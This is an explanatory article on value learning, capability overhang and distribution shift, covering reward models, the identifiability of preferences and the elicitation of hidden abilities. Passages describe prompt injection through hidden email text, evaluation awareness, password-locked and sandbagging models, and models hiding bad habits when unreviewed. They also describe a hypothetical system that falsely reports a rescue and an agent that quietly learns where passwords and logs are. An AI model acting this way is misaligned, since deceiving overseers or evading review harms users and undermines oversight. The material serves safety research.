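# Value Learning Under Capability Overhang and Across Deployment Settings

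## What are value learning, capability overhang and distribution shift?

Value learning is a way of building AI systems that infer what people want from their choices, ratings, corrections or written principles, instead of following a goal that a programmer has fully specified. The companies behind today's chatbots all use some form of it. It has two well-known weaknesses, both of which arise because people can judge only a small sample of what a system might do. The system may have abilities that people never judged, which is one meaning of capability overhang. People also use the system in situations unlike those in which they judged it, a mismatch that statisticians call distribution shift. Either can occur without the other, but they do the most damage together.

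### Learning values in full, or just enough

The case for value learning starts with how bad people are at writing values down. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), an early paper on the subject, uses the goal of curing cancer as an example. The stated goal doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. A programmer can add prohibitions, but only against the failures she has thought of. Soares compares the task to recognising cats in video. Nobody can write down rules for what a cat looks like, but a program can learn to recognise one from labelled examples, and perhaps it could learn which outcomes are good in a similar way.

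In the ambitious version of value learning, which Shah (2018) set out in *What is ambitious value learning?*, the system infers a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) that captures what humans care about well enough that a machine maximising it would do better for people than they could do for themselves. Shah treated this only as a question of definition, so he assumed unlimited computing power and unlimited data, including the power to place a person in any simulated environment and watch what she does. He listed distribution shift among the practical problems that these assumptions set aside, and anyone working with a finite set of examples still has to deal with it.

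Narrow value learning aims to do a particular task the way its user wants. The simplest method is imitation, which limits the system to roughly the level of the person it copies. Learning from people's judgements avoids that limit, since people can often tell a good result from a bad one even when they could have produced neither. Narrow systems vary greatly in the range of inputs they must handle sensibly, which is tiny for a program that learns which food someone likes and huge for one that helps with life plans. Commercial language models don't fit neatly into the narrow category, because their developers use narrow methods, collecting judgements on particular replies to particular requests, but sell the result for almost any purpose.

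On both versions somebody has to do the judging. The overseer is the person or system that judges a model's behaviour and supplies the feedback, and it is often another AI model. (Whether any amount of feedback can single out one set of values is a further difficulty, since many different sets would have produced the same judgements.)

### How developers train a language model today

Suppose a developer trains an assistant for chat. Some months later, a kitchen equipment wholesaler connects the assistant to its email, shared files and customer records, and the office manager asks it to deal with the unpaid invoices.

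The assistant began as a base model. The first stage of training, pretraining, teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Most companies don't publish the details, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code, then another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, to teach it to handle long documents. A base model has a great deal of knowledge, but it only continues the text it is given, even when that text is a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave a base model the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplied the right name, then continued with text about executive orders, plant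 breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

Next, the developer fine-tunes the model on many examples of requests paired with good answers, and the model learns to answer requests.

Then the overseer compares. Two drafts of a payment reminder come up side by side, and a rater picks the better one. From many thousands of such choices the developer fits a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a numerical score, r. The usual formula for relating scores to choices is

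P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Under this formula, the chance that a rater prefers draft A depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. Equal scores give an even chance. A lead of 1 gives A about a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of 3 about 95 per cent. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score of 5 has no meaning by itself. The formula also treats disagreement between raters as noise around a single scale of quality. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as a further drawback that pairwise choices may hide how strongly a rater felt.

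The reward model can score any reply, including replies unlike any that raters saw. That makes it a proxy, a measurable or learned stand-in for people's actual objective.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which keeps the assistant's replies closer to the kind that the reward model can score reliably.

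Real training recipes are messier than this. Ettinger and colleagues used no separate reward model in their comparison stage. They trained the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected replies, then used reinforcement learning that drew heavily on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Lambert reports that some developers in 2026 train several specialist models and then teach a single model to reproduce all their skills; Kimi K3 learned from nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 from more than ten. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developers also keep revising the comparisons, safety policies and reward models in production.

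Alignment training refers to the stages after pretraining in which developers try to shape a model's values and conduct. Other stages after pretraining teach skills. For example, training a model for weeks on coding problems with checkable answers improves its coding without using anyone's preferences about how to treat a customer.

The last ingredient is a model specification, which some companies call a constitution. It is a developer's written description of how its model should behave. Anthropic (2026) describes the later training of its Claude models as aimed at an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution. OpenAI, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), wrote that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions do not cover a situation. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI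 Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes an example from the new text in which a user is about to send an angry email and might regret it later. The model may raise this point but should not treat its own guess about the user's later view as the user's decision. This guidance is sensible, but writing it down does not ensure that the model follows it. OpenAI acknowledged that current models do not yet fully reflect the document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026).

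### Four uses of the word "overhang"

People who talk about an overhang in AI may have quite different things in mind.

One kind of overhang, usually called a hardware overhang, is idle computing power. If the world's computers could already run a far more capable program than anyone has written, a great many copies could start running together as soon as someone writes it.

Capability overhang can also refer to ability that a model already has but nobody has drawn out. Elicitation means drawing it out through prompting, tools or light further training. Lambert cites OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its makers redid the post-training and left most of the pretraining unchanged. He compares this to a Formula 1 team that makes most of its speed gains in a season without changing the chassis. He thinks this view of training fits light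 training best and fits less well at the leading companies, which now spend heavily on reinforcement learning.

A third use of "capability overhang" measures an agent's ability relative to its overseer. Suppose an agent explores a company's computers during ordinary work and learns where the passwords are and which program writes the logs. Each step looks innocent and receives no penalty. The agent can now make plans that it has never carried out and that no overseer has evaluated.

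In January 2026, OpenAI used the phrase "capability overhang" in a different sense. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how ordinary users use them. A companion post, OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), compares what the tools can do with the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. Among subscribers on the same paid plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens (the tokens the model produces while it thinks) as the median user. This measures how intensively people use the model, and OpenAI calls it an imperfect proxy.

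From here on, capability overhang means abilities that a model has, or that someone can give it with little effort through prompting, tools or light tuning, and that raters either never tested or could not judge. This definition combines the elicitation and overseer senses, because feedback cannot have covered an ability that nobody had drawn out. It differs from OpenAI's sense because it does not depend on how many people use an ability. OpenAI reports that 19 per cent of active users on its business plan had never tried data analysis. If raters tested data analysis thoroughly, it is not part of the overhang as defined here, however few people use it. Conversely, if raters could not tell a sound program from a subtly broken one, a model's ability to write very long programs counts even if it is well known and used daily.

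The two senses overlap in one case. OpenAI urges its customers to move from asking questions to delegating whole tasks, which are the uses that feedback from chat covered least.

### Distribution shift and where it comes from

The training distribution is the range of situations on which developers trained or evaluated a model, together with how often each occurred. The deployment distribution is the range of situations in which the model is actually used, with their frequencies. Distribution shift is any difference between the two. A situation is out of distribution if it falls outside the range covered in training.

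The frequency of each kind of case matters as well as the range of cases. Suppose the assistant mishandles 1 in 100 ordinary requests, and half of all requests that touch on somebody else's confidential information. If confidential requests made up 1 in 1,000 training cases, its overall failure rate in training was about 1 per cent. In a mailbox where they make up 1 in 5, the same assistant would fail on nearly 11 per cent of requests, with no change to the model.

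Soares retells an old machine learning parable that shows why ordinary testing can miss the problem. Researchers wanted a program to recognise tanks hidden in woods. They photographed empty woods on a sunny day and woods with tanks on a cloudy one. The program scored extremely well, even on photographs held back from training, and then did badly on new pictures. It had learned to tell bright images from dark ones. The held-back photographs could not reveal this because they came from the same two days.

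For a language model, the most obvious source of distribution shift is new people with new tasks. For example, the raters who judged payment reminders may never have seen a dispute over a faulty oven.

New tools change more, because they change both what the model can do and what inputs can reach it. An assistant with a mailbox reads text that strangers wrote, and some of them hide instructions in it. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden text telling the model to forward the user's private messages. On one benchmark of such attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Haiku 5.5 in 0.2 per cent of cases when the model was coding, 4.0 per cent when it used tools, and 24.4 per cent when it operated a computer through its screen. Some of this difference may come from the openings each setting offers an attacker, so the figures do not isolate the model's own conduct.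 Even so, they make it hard to infer a model's safety in one setting from a result in another.

The optimiser's own search can also cause distribution shift, even when nobody outside has changed anything. Reinforcement learning changes which replies the assistant writes, and after enough of it the reward model is scoring kinds of replies that no rater compared. Soares gives an example from hardware. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used a search algorithm to design a circuit that oscillates. On the real board, the circuit used the printed tracks as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines, though the designers had not thought of radio as part of the problem.

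A test can differ from real use, even when the two look alike to the tester, if the model can tell them apart. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic found that the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguished evaluations from real use, though the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. OpenAI has tried to address this problem in its new specification. The passage Mowshowitz quotes directs a model to treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task shows signs of being a test, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise.

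A system that goes on acting on the intended values when the distribution shifts shows robust generalisation. One way to fall short is plain incompetence: the assistant cannot work the new software. The other is goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit, in a new setting, of a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Regret puts a size on the loss. If J(π) is how well a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) does on average by the true objective, and π* is the best policy available, then

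Regret(π) = J(π*) − J(π)

Both terms are averages over situations, so regret depends on how those situations are distributed. A policy may have almost no regret in chat but a lot when it works in a mailbox.

### How the problems join

In the wholesaler example, when the assistant was asked in chat to deal with unpaid invoices, it wrote a draft. Raters liked drafts that were polite and complete and that seemed to settle the matter. The assistant could not send anything itself, so a person always read the draft before a customer did, and the assistant never had to learn from raters' comparisons when to hold back.

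With the company's tools, the assistant is in an agentic setting, meaning that it takes actions over many steps instead of answering in a chat. Suppose it can read mail, search files, send messages, delete them and edit customer records. These five kinds of action make 15,625 possible sequences of six steps, and adding a sixth kind raises the number to 46,656. Most of these sequences are pointless, and many of the rest raise no question of values. Others raise questions such as whether to send a final demand to a customer who is disputing the bill, quote one customer's contract in a message to another, or mark an old debt as settled because the list looks tidier that way. The assistant may have learned to do what the manager would want, or to produce what looks finished to a reader. Either would have won the same comparisons in chat, but they lead to different actions once nobody reads the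 message before it goes out.

Distribution shift alone would have been fairly mild here. An assistant that can only draft would write some poor drafts if it were moved to an unfamiliar trade. Capability overhang alone might also do little harm, because an assistant that stays in chat and gets familiar requests has no occasion to use its untested abilities. With access to the mailbox, the assistant has that occasion. Every untested ability adds situations in which the learned values must extrapolate, and a new deployment brings those situations about.

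The developer can collect judgements on email tasks when it revises its training data, but each round of feedback covers only the tools and users the assistant has at the time. If the wholesaler connects its bank account the following week, the assistant can make payments before any rater has compared two of them.

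## Can human feedback determine which values a system learns?

More feedback is the usual remedy when a system has learned the wrong thing, and it often works. But more feedback cannot help if every example fits the wrong values as well as the right ones. This can happen even with honest, attentive raters and any number of examples.

### A thousand hotel bookings

Suppose a travel assistant watches a user make 1,000 choices, each between two hotels. In every pair, one hotel is both cheaper and nearer to her meeting, and she always chooses it. The assistant is trying to infer her reward function, a rule that gives each option a number for how much she values it. It considers two candidates, one that depends only on price and one that depends only on distance.

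A Bayesian learner keeps odds between its hypotheses. After each observation it multiplies them by the ratio of the probabilities that the hypotheses gave to what it observed:

odds after = odds before × P(choice | price) / P(choice | distance)

Suppose the learner starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of price and assumes that she slips in 5 per cent of choices. The probability that she takes the cheaper, nearer hotel is then 0.95 under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds are still 3 to 1 after 1,000 such choices, and more of them would not change the odds.

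On her next trip, the cheap hotel is across town and the expensive one is next door to the meeting. She takes the expensive one. That choice had a probability of 0.95 under the distance hypothesis and 0.05 under the price hypothesis, so the odds shift by a factor of 19, to about 6 to 1 in favour of distance.

The usual formula for raters' choices implies that slips are more likely when two hotels are nearly equal in value. If so, even the first 1,000 choices may provide some evidence, because two hotels may differ widely in price but only slightly in distance. How reliable that evidence is depends on whether the assumption about slips is correct.

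One choice that separates the two features does not show exactly how much the user cares about each. She may care about both, and any mixture of the two fits the first 1,000 choices. If she chose the nearer hotel, which cost £40 more and saved her two kilometres, then a kilometre is worth at least £20 to her, unless she chose by mistake. Narrowing that down takes more choices, with other prices and distances.

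This causes her no problems while cheap hotels are also near, but it does in a city where the cheap hotels are out by the airport. An assistant that competently kept minimising price there would be an example of goal misgeneralisation.

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) define the feasible set as the rewards that fit the feedback equally well. They propose choosing the option that does best under the least favourable reward in that set. A travel assistant built this way would look for a hotel that is tolerable on both counts. This limits the damage, but fewer actions are tolerable under every candidate reward when the feedback leaves more open.

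### Asking the right question

When feedback fits more than one hypothesis about what the user wants, it would be better for the system to ask. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes active learning, in which the learner keeps every hypothesis that still fits and asks a person to label a case that those hypotheses classify differently. One labelled photograph of a tank in sunshine, for example, would have exposed the tank classifier that had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. If each answer eliminates half the remaining hypotheses, ten answers are enough to reduce a thousand to one.

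The efficiency of active learning depends on whether the learner's hypotheses include the right one. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that active learning methods usually assumed either that the set of hypotheses was very simple or that test cases came from a distribution the learner could already sample in training. Neither assumption suits human values.

In an example from Soares, programmers give a system examples of happy people, rated highly, and of people suffering, rated poorly. The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable. Animatronic puppets would satisfy that rule, and the programmers didn't include a low-rated puppet to exclude it. Soares wants the system to notice which features the examples leave open and ask about them, a task known as inductive ambiguity identification. But examples leave an enormous number of features open,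 so the system might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation, and not ask whether brains are necessary until long after the programmers have lost interest.

Even a well-chosen question needs a rater who can answer it, and for very long programs there may be none.

### Wants and mistakes

The hotel user chose what she wanted, apart from rare slips. Real people also make systematic mistakes, so a learner has to infer from the same behaviour both what a person wants and how well she pursues it.

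Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) formalized this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call a person's way of turning wants into actions a planner, p, which maps a reward function R to a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The learner sees π and must recover the pair (p, R). To keep the problem as easy as possible, they assumed the learner knows π completely, so it can already predict everything the person will do.

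Even then, every possible reward function fits. For any R there is a planner that ignores R and produces π regardless. A less trivial example is a traveller who likes to be near her meetings and chooses well. Her bookings also fit a traveller who likes to be far from her meetings and always picks the hotel that she herself ranks lowest. In symbols, let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

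−p(−R) = p(R) = π

Both accounts predict every booking correctly. They lead to different results only when the assistant uses what it has learned to choose for her. An assistant that accepted the second account would send her to the far end of the city.

The possible loss is large. Write J<sub>R</sub>(π) for how well a policy does under R. An earlier version of the work, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, contains a short proof that rests on adding up a policy's regret under R and under −R. The policy's own score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels:

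Regret under R + Regret under −R = best possible J<sub>R</sub> − worst possible J<sub>R</sub>

If behaviour cannot rule out either R or −R, every policy has a regret of at least half the full range under at least one of them.

When several hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measured the simplicity of a pair of planner p and reward R by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. On this measure, (p, R) and (−p, −R) are almost equally simple, since two minus signs turn one into the other. Some absurd pairs are among the simplest. One combines a planner that always produces π with a reward of zero for everything. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Given a program for π, each of these needs only a few more lines. They argue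 that a sensible account needs many more because it has to record how strongly each bias acts. For example, seeing an irrelevant number shifts the price people offer for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that sensible accounts are longer, which the paper labels a conjecture. A complicated account of a person's wants and biases could be the shortest program that generates their behaviour, just as complicated laws of physics may be the shortest description of many events. The tie between R and −R does not depend on the conjecture.

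To break the tie, the learner needs what Mindermann and Armstrong call a normative assumption. This is a belief about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as roughly rational, that observing behaviour cannot establish. They compare the problem to Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" alone. People make such assumptions about each other all the time. If a man runs for a train, misses it and swears, onlookers assume that he wanted to catch it. Because people often agree in these judgements, Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share the assumptions behind them.

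Work that succeeds in inferring preferences builds in assumptions about how the agent plans. Evans and colleagues, for instance, inferred which restaurants an agent liked from its routes through a small simulated town. Armstrong and Mindermann noted that the method considered only six planners, none of them anti-rational (choosing the actions that least satisfy the agent's preferences).

The standard reward model also makes a normative assumption, that raters are more likely to pick the better draft than the worse one. This assumption rules out −R, but it also makes the model count every systematic mistake as a preference. If raters favour long replies because length looks like effort, the reward model will treat length as something people want.

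### How accurate must the model of human error be?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano isolated this difficulty in what he called the easy goal inference problem. The task is to find any reasonable representation of what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what she would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano considered even this problem far from solved. A system could use the table to imitate her perfectly, but to do better than she does, it has to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. Predicting her behaviour more accurately doesn't help with that, because accurate predictions reproduce the mistakes too.

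Simple models of human error have been good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another. Christiano doubted that they would be good enough for designing a city or running a company. A system that only had to avoid catastrophes might manage with a cruder model, since it would need to recognise only the errors relevant to catastrophic actions.

The most common error model is noisy rationality, in which people usually take the better action and err at random. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested learners that assume this about people who are irrational in other ways. In one of their simulated grids, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she cannot see the one further off. A learner that assumes she is far-sighted infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one. Across their tests, using the wrong model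 reduced performance by much more than performance varied between kinds of irrationality. A learner with the correct model sometimes inferred the reward better from an irrational person than from a rational one.

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters how fast reward inference degrades as the model gets worse. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one alarming result and one reassuring one. The alarming result concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of demonstrations, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can make the inferred reward badly wrong. The proof constructs a person whose behavior departs from the model on exactly the actions the learner recorded, which is an unlikely coincidence.

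The reassuring result excludes such people. It assumes, roughly, that behaviour responds smoothly and consistently to reward: if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never turns her towards vanilla. (Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where this fails.) Then

average of ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average of KL(true behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour)

θ* stands for the numbers that define the true reward and θ̂ for the inferred ones. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and c is a positive constant that is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. If the KL between the person's actual behaviour and the model of it halves, so does the upper bound on the squared error in the inferred reward.

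Their experiments supported this. They simulated people who overestimated their control or overvalued near-term rewards in three grid worlds, and people who misjudged the effect of thrust in a lunar landing game. In each case, a small error in the model of the person came with a small error in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten real people playing the landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted their model of the player from a near-perfect pilot towards one that flew like these people, their estimate of where the players were trying to land steadily improved.

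This is good evidence that better psychology improves value learning, at least when the question is as well posed as "where is the landing pad?" Three limits matter for systems in wider use. Hong and colleagues assumed that ideal data would single out one true reward, which sets aside the kind of ambiguity in the hotel example. The bound averages only over situations the person visits. It also limits the error in the reward's parameters but not the loss from acting on them, and a new environment can turn a small disagreement between two rewards into a large difference in outcome.

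*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning what they like. It proves that if an observer knows only that a person's average regret shrinks towards zero, the observer can recover her favourite action in each situation but, in general, nothing about how she ranks the others. An assistant needs that ranking when the favourite is unavailable. Assuming that she is noisily rational makes a guarantee on the whole reward function possible, but the guarantee depends on how often she visited each situation.

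### When a value and a surface feature coincide

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) runs a version of the hotel example as an experiment on language models. The model's prompt contains a series of one user's choices, each between two AI agents. The user always prefers the same value and the same surface feature together. For instance, she might always choose an agent that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes informally. The model then has to predict her choice when the pairings are swapped, so that the harm-avoiding agent writes informally and the fair one writes formally.

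Nine models followed the value in 30% of trials on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and every model scored below chance. The number of examples made almost no difference. The rate was 31% with the fewest examples and 30% with 40, as expected if additional examples supply no evidence to separate the explanations. The score shows which explanation the models default to when the evidence supports them equally.

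Larger models did slightly worse overall, though the larger model did better in two of five comparisons within a family. Asking models to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25, apparently because their reasoning focused on the surface features. All nine models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

A score of 0.30 may not be bad. Someone who has chosen the formal agent forty times may well like formality, and formality is easier to spot than a moral principle. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value-aligned choice is not always reasonable. To check that the descriptions expressed the intended values, they told participants which value a user held, and 91 per cent of the participants' predictions matched it. But those participants did not have to infer the value from the user's choices, so the check does not provide a human score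 to compare with 0.30.

Even when the prompt explicitly told the models to follow the underlying value, the average rose only to 0.33, which counts against the charitable reading. The models did well when the prompt named the value that each option expressed, so much of the difficulty seems to be working out which value connects the examples.

The experiment involved no training. Feedback during training changes the model itself, includes far more examples and rarely pairs a value with a surface feature so perfectly. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of how an assistant will interpret a new user's habits than of which values it learns from alignment training.

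### What pretraining supplies

A language model can draw on much more than a preference for short programs. In its pretraining text, people explain what they want, regret their mistakes and criticise each other's. This text is also behaviour, and taking it at face value is a normative assumption, though hardly a contentious one. It gives the model good reason to dismiss the hypothesis that the traveller wants to be far from her meetings, and to consider brains before wind patterns.

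Pretraining fills gaps that feedback leaves, but how it fills them depends on the model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten reward models built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama language models. Each reward model scored every word or word piece in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

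The pattern held more widely. Reward models built on Llama ranked words about achievement and ability higher than those built on Gemma did, and words about relationships lower. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the underlying language models before any preference training. They then trained reward models on each base with identical data and settings, and the difference persisted. One-word answers are very different from decisions about customers' money, and love and freedom are both recognisably human values. Pretraining seems to have given both model families broadly human values without ensuring that they ranked those values the same way.

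Barnett (2023) made a bolder claim about pretraining in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He argued that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as reliably as an ordinary person, and could do so openly, in answer to questions. Researchers had once expected a function that did this to be hard to specify. If a developer can ask a model whether an outcome is good, much of that problem looks easier. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes.

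Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works with Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that he had never expected a very intelligent system to have trouble predicting human approval. He said the hard part was getting values into a system's preferences rather than its predictions. Another reply compared asking GPT-4 for moral advice to phoning a stranger, which is also easy but doesn't solve the alignment problem either. Others thought the comparison was unfair because a developer can build a language model into the system, where it shares all the context. One asked what evidence would show that a model only predicts human preferences and doesn't have any.

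Barnett's argument weakens the older worry that a machine would have no adequate concept of what people value. But feedback must still select that concept from all the others the model has learned. It is especially hard to distinguish what a person would want if she knew the facts from what she will approve. The two agree in almost every example that a careful rater labels, and differ when the rater approves something by mistake.

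In a case from Soares, an operator asks a system to take a friend into hiding. The system can bring the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and spend what it saves on making the operator's life better. Either way, it reports that the friend is safe. An operator who trusts the report may well rate the second outcome higher. This choice separates the two concepts, as the expensive hotel separated distance from price, but the operator's honest feedback favours the wrong one.

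## What follows when a model can do more than its feedback has tested?

A system can be able to carry out a rescue without sound feedback on how to use that ability. This happens when an operator gives bad feedback on the rescue because he wrongly believes that his friend is safe, or gives no feedback because he has never asked for a rescue.

A little notation makes this exact. Let B(c) be the set of behaviours that someone can get from a model by spending at most an effort c on prompts, tools or light tuning. Let F be the set of behaviours that feedback has exercised and judged correctly, meaning as people would judge them if they knew the relevant facts. The capability overhang is everything in B(c) that is not in F:

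O(c) = B(c) \ F

A behaviour here is an action in a kind of situation, so sending a reminder to a customer who disputes the bill is a different behaviour from sending one to a customer who forgot. The definition does not imply that the model will act badly in O(c). Its learned values may carry over perfectly well, but nobody has tested whether they do.

The overhang can grow while the model stays the same. If someone publishes a better prompting technique, people can elicit more behaviours with the same effort, so B(c) expands. More feedback shrinks the overhang only if the raters judge correctly.

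B needs a limit on effort because almost any model can learn almost anything with enough training. Without one, B would include abilities that the model lacks and would have to be taught.

### Drawing out an ability or teaching a new one

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, separate the two by measuring how much information a model takes in during training. They imagine that Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model. Bob has a list of questions, and Alice sends him the answers one at a time. She uses a code in which answers that the model expects are short and surprising ones are long. After each answer, both of them train their copies on it. The excess description length is the length of Alice's whole message, minus what the same number of fresh answers would cost with the finished model:

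EDL = Σ (ℓ<sub>i</sub> − L)

Here ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the model's loss in bits on answer i just before it trains on that answer, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

Suppose a model starts by guessing on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, so its loss is one bit per answer. If the first example shows the model what the task is and it answers every later question correctly, the excess is 1 bit. If the loss instead falls steadily from one bit to zero over the 1,000 examples, the excess is about 500 bits. If the correct answers were set by coin tosses, the model never improves and the excess is zero. The first two models had the same score before training, and only training showed that the first already had the ability.

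*Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper, applied this measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. It found that a few bits in a single example could often unlock a large part of a model's best performance, while teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

The 2025 NeurIPS paper *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limited how many of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) training could change. Changing 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Changing thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent. Changing 100 parameters can add little new knowledge, so most of the gain must have come from knowledge already in the model.

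Half is the best case, and some of the gap may be due to format, since a small change can get a base model to answer questions instead of continuing them. This matters less for the overhang, because feedback hasn't tested an ability that was hidden by the wrong format either.

Elicitation can substantially improve a model's performance even without further training. Techniques include giving the model a command line or having it write several answers and keep the best. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

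### Why a failed search is weak evidence

Researchers test elicitation by hiding a skill in a model and then trying to recover it. They train the model to show the skill only when the prompt contains a password, then try to bring it out without the password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the skill, even when the demonstrations covered only part of the subject. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably, and it needs someone who can judge the model's answers.

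*The Elicitation Game* compared methods for recovering hidden abilities and added a tougher lock based on circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen inputs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of locked model, while steering (altering a model's internal activity as it runs) did not. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability behind the tougher lock, so an evaluator who used only prompts would have wrongly reported that the model couldn't write the code.

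How much a failed attempt should change an evaluator's mind depends on how often her method finds abilities that exist. Suppose she thinks a model is equally likely to have an ability or lack it, and her method finds such abilities 60 per cent of the time when they exist. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability falls from 50 per cent to about 29 per cent. A method that works 95 per cent of the time would bring it below 5 per cent. Running the weaker method ten times doesn't help much if it fails for the same reason each time.

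She also needs a source for the 60 per cent figure, and the obvious one is the success rate on planted abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately underperform, warns that password locks may be easier to undo than underperformance that arises from a model's own goals or reasoning. If so, an estimate based on planted abilities is too high.

Failure can also have more ordinary causes. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a model may work best in a way that no person would demonstrate. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as the human participants. A model trained to copy the humans might have done worse than one left to its own methods. The same essay considers a developer who has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the others.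 The training would not correct a model that held back only on one of the test tasks.

Tests can miss a model's hidden behaviour as easily as its hidden skills. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five small models to each have a bad habit, such as leaving out obvious risks, but to show it only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the reply. Each model was paired with a control that lacked the habit. Ten standard attacks, which supplied words as if the model had written them or had it play another character, drew out the habit equally often from the models that had it and from the controls.

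Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 450 blatant examples of the habit, changing only 5 per cent of that model's parameters. In all five pairs, the model that already had the habit showed it more strongly than its control. Training too many parameters closed the gap, because the controls could learn the habit from scratch. When too few were trained, neither model learned anything.

The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a publicly available model, claim to have run code it had not run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues attached a small set of extra parameters to the model and trained 5 per cent of them, it fabricated 64 per cent as much as when they trained all of them, and it showed neither of the other two behaviours. An auditor still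 has to guess which behaviour to look for before she can write the examples, and Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

### Has reinforcement learning already used up the overhang?

Some researchers doubt that models have many untapped abilities. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever works, so it should have drawn out most of the abilities that were easy to reach on the tasks it covers. Performance on those tasks puts a rough ceiling on what better elicitation could achieve on messier ones. Spending far more computing power on each request might give results like those of a model six to twelve months newer, but few users would pay for it. People who made this argument when GPT-5 was new thought the overhang had been steady or shrinking since GPT-4.

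Others reply that each generation of users has found abilities that earlier users missed, and that earlier post-training had left much ability unused, as became clear with reasoning models. Agents that ran simulated shops or used a computer through its graphical interface still made mistakes that were much rarer in coding, where developers had put in far more work. One explanation is that developers had not fully elicited the models' abilities on these tasks. Another, at least for graphical interfaces, is that the work is harder for these models than coding.

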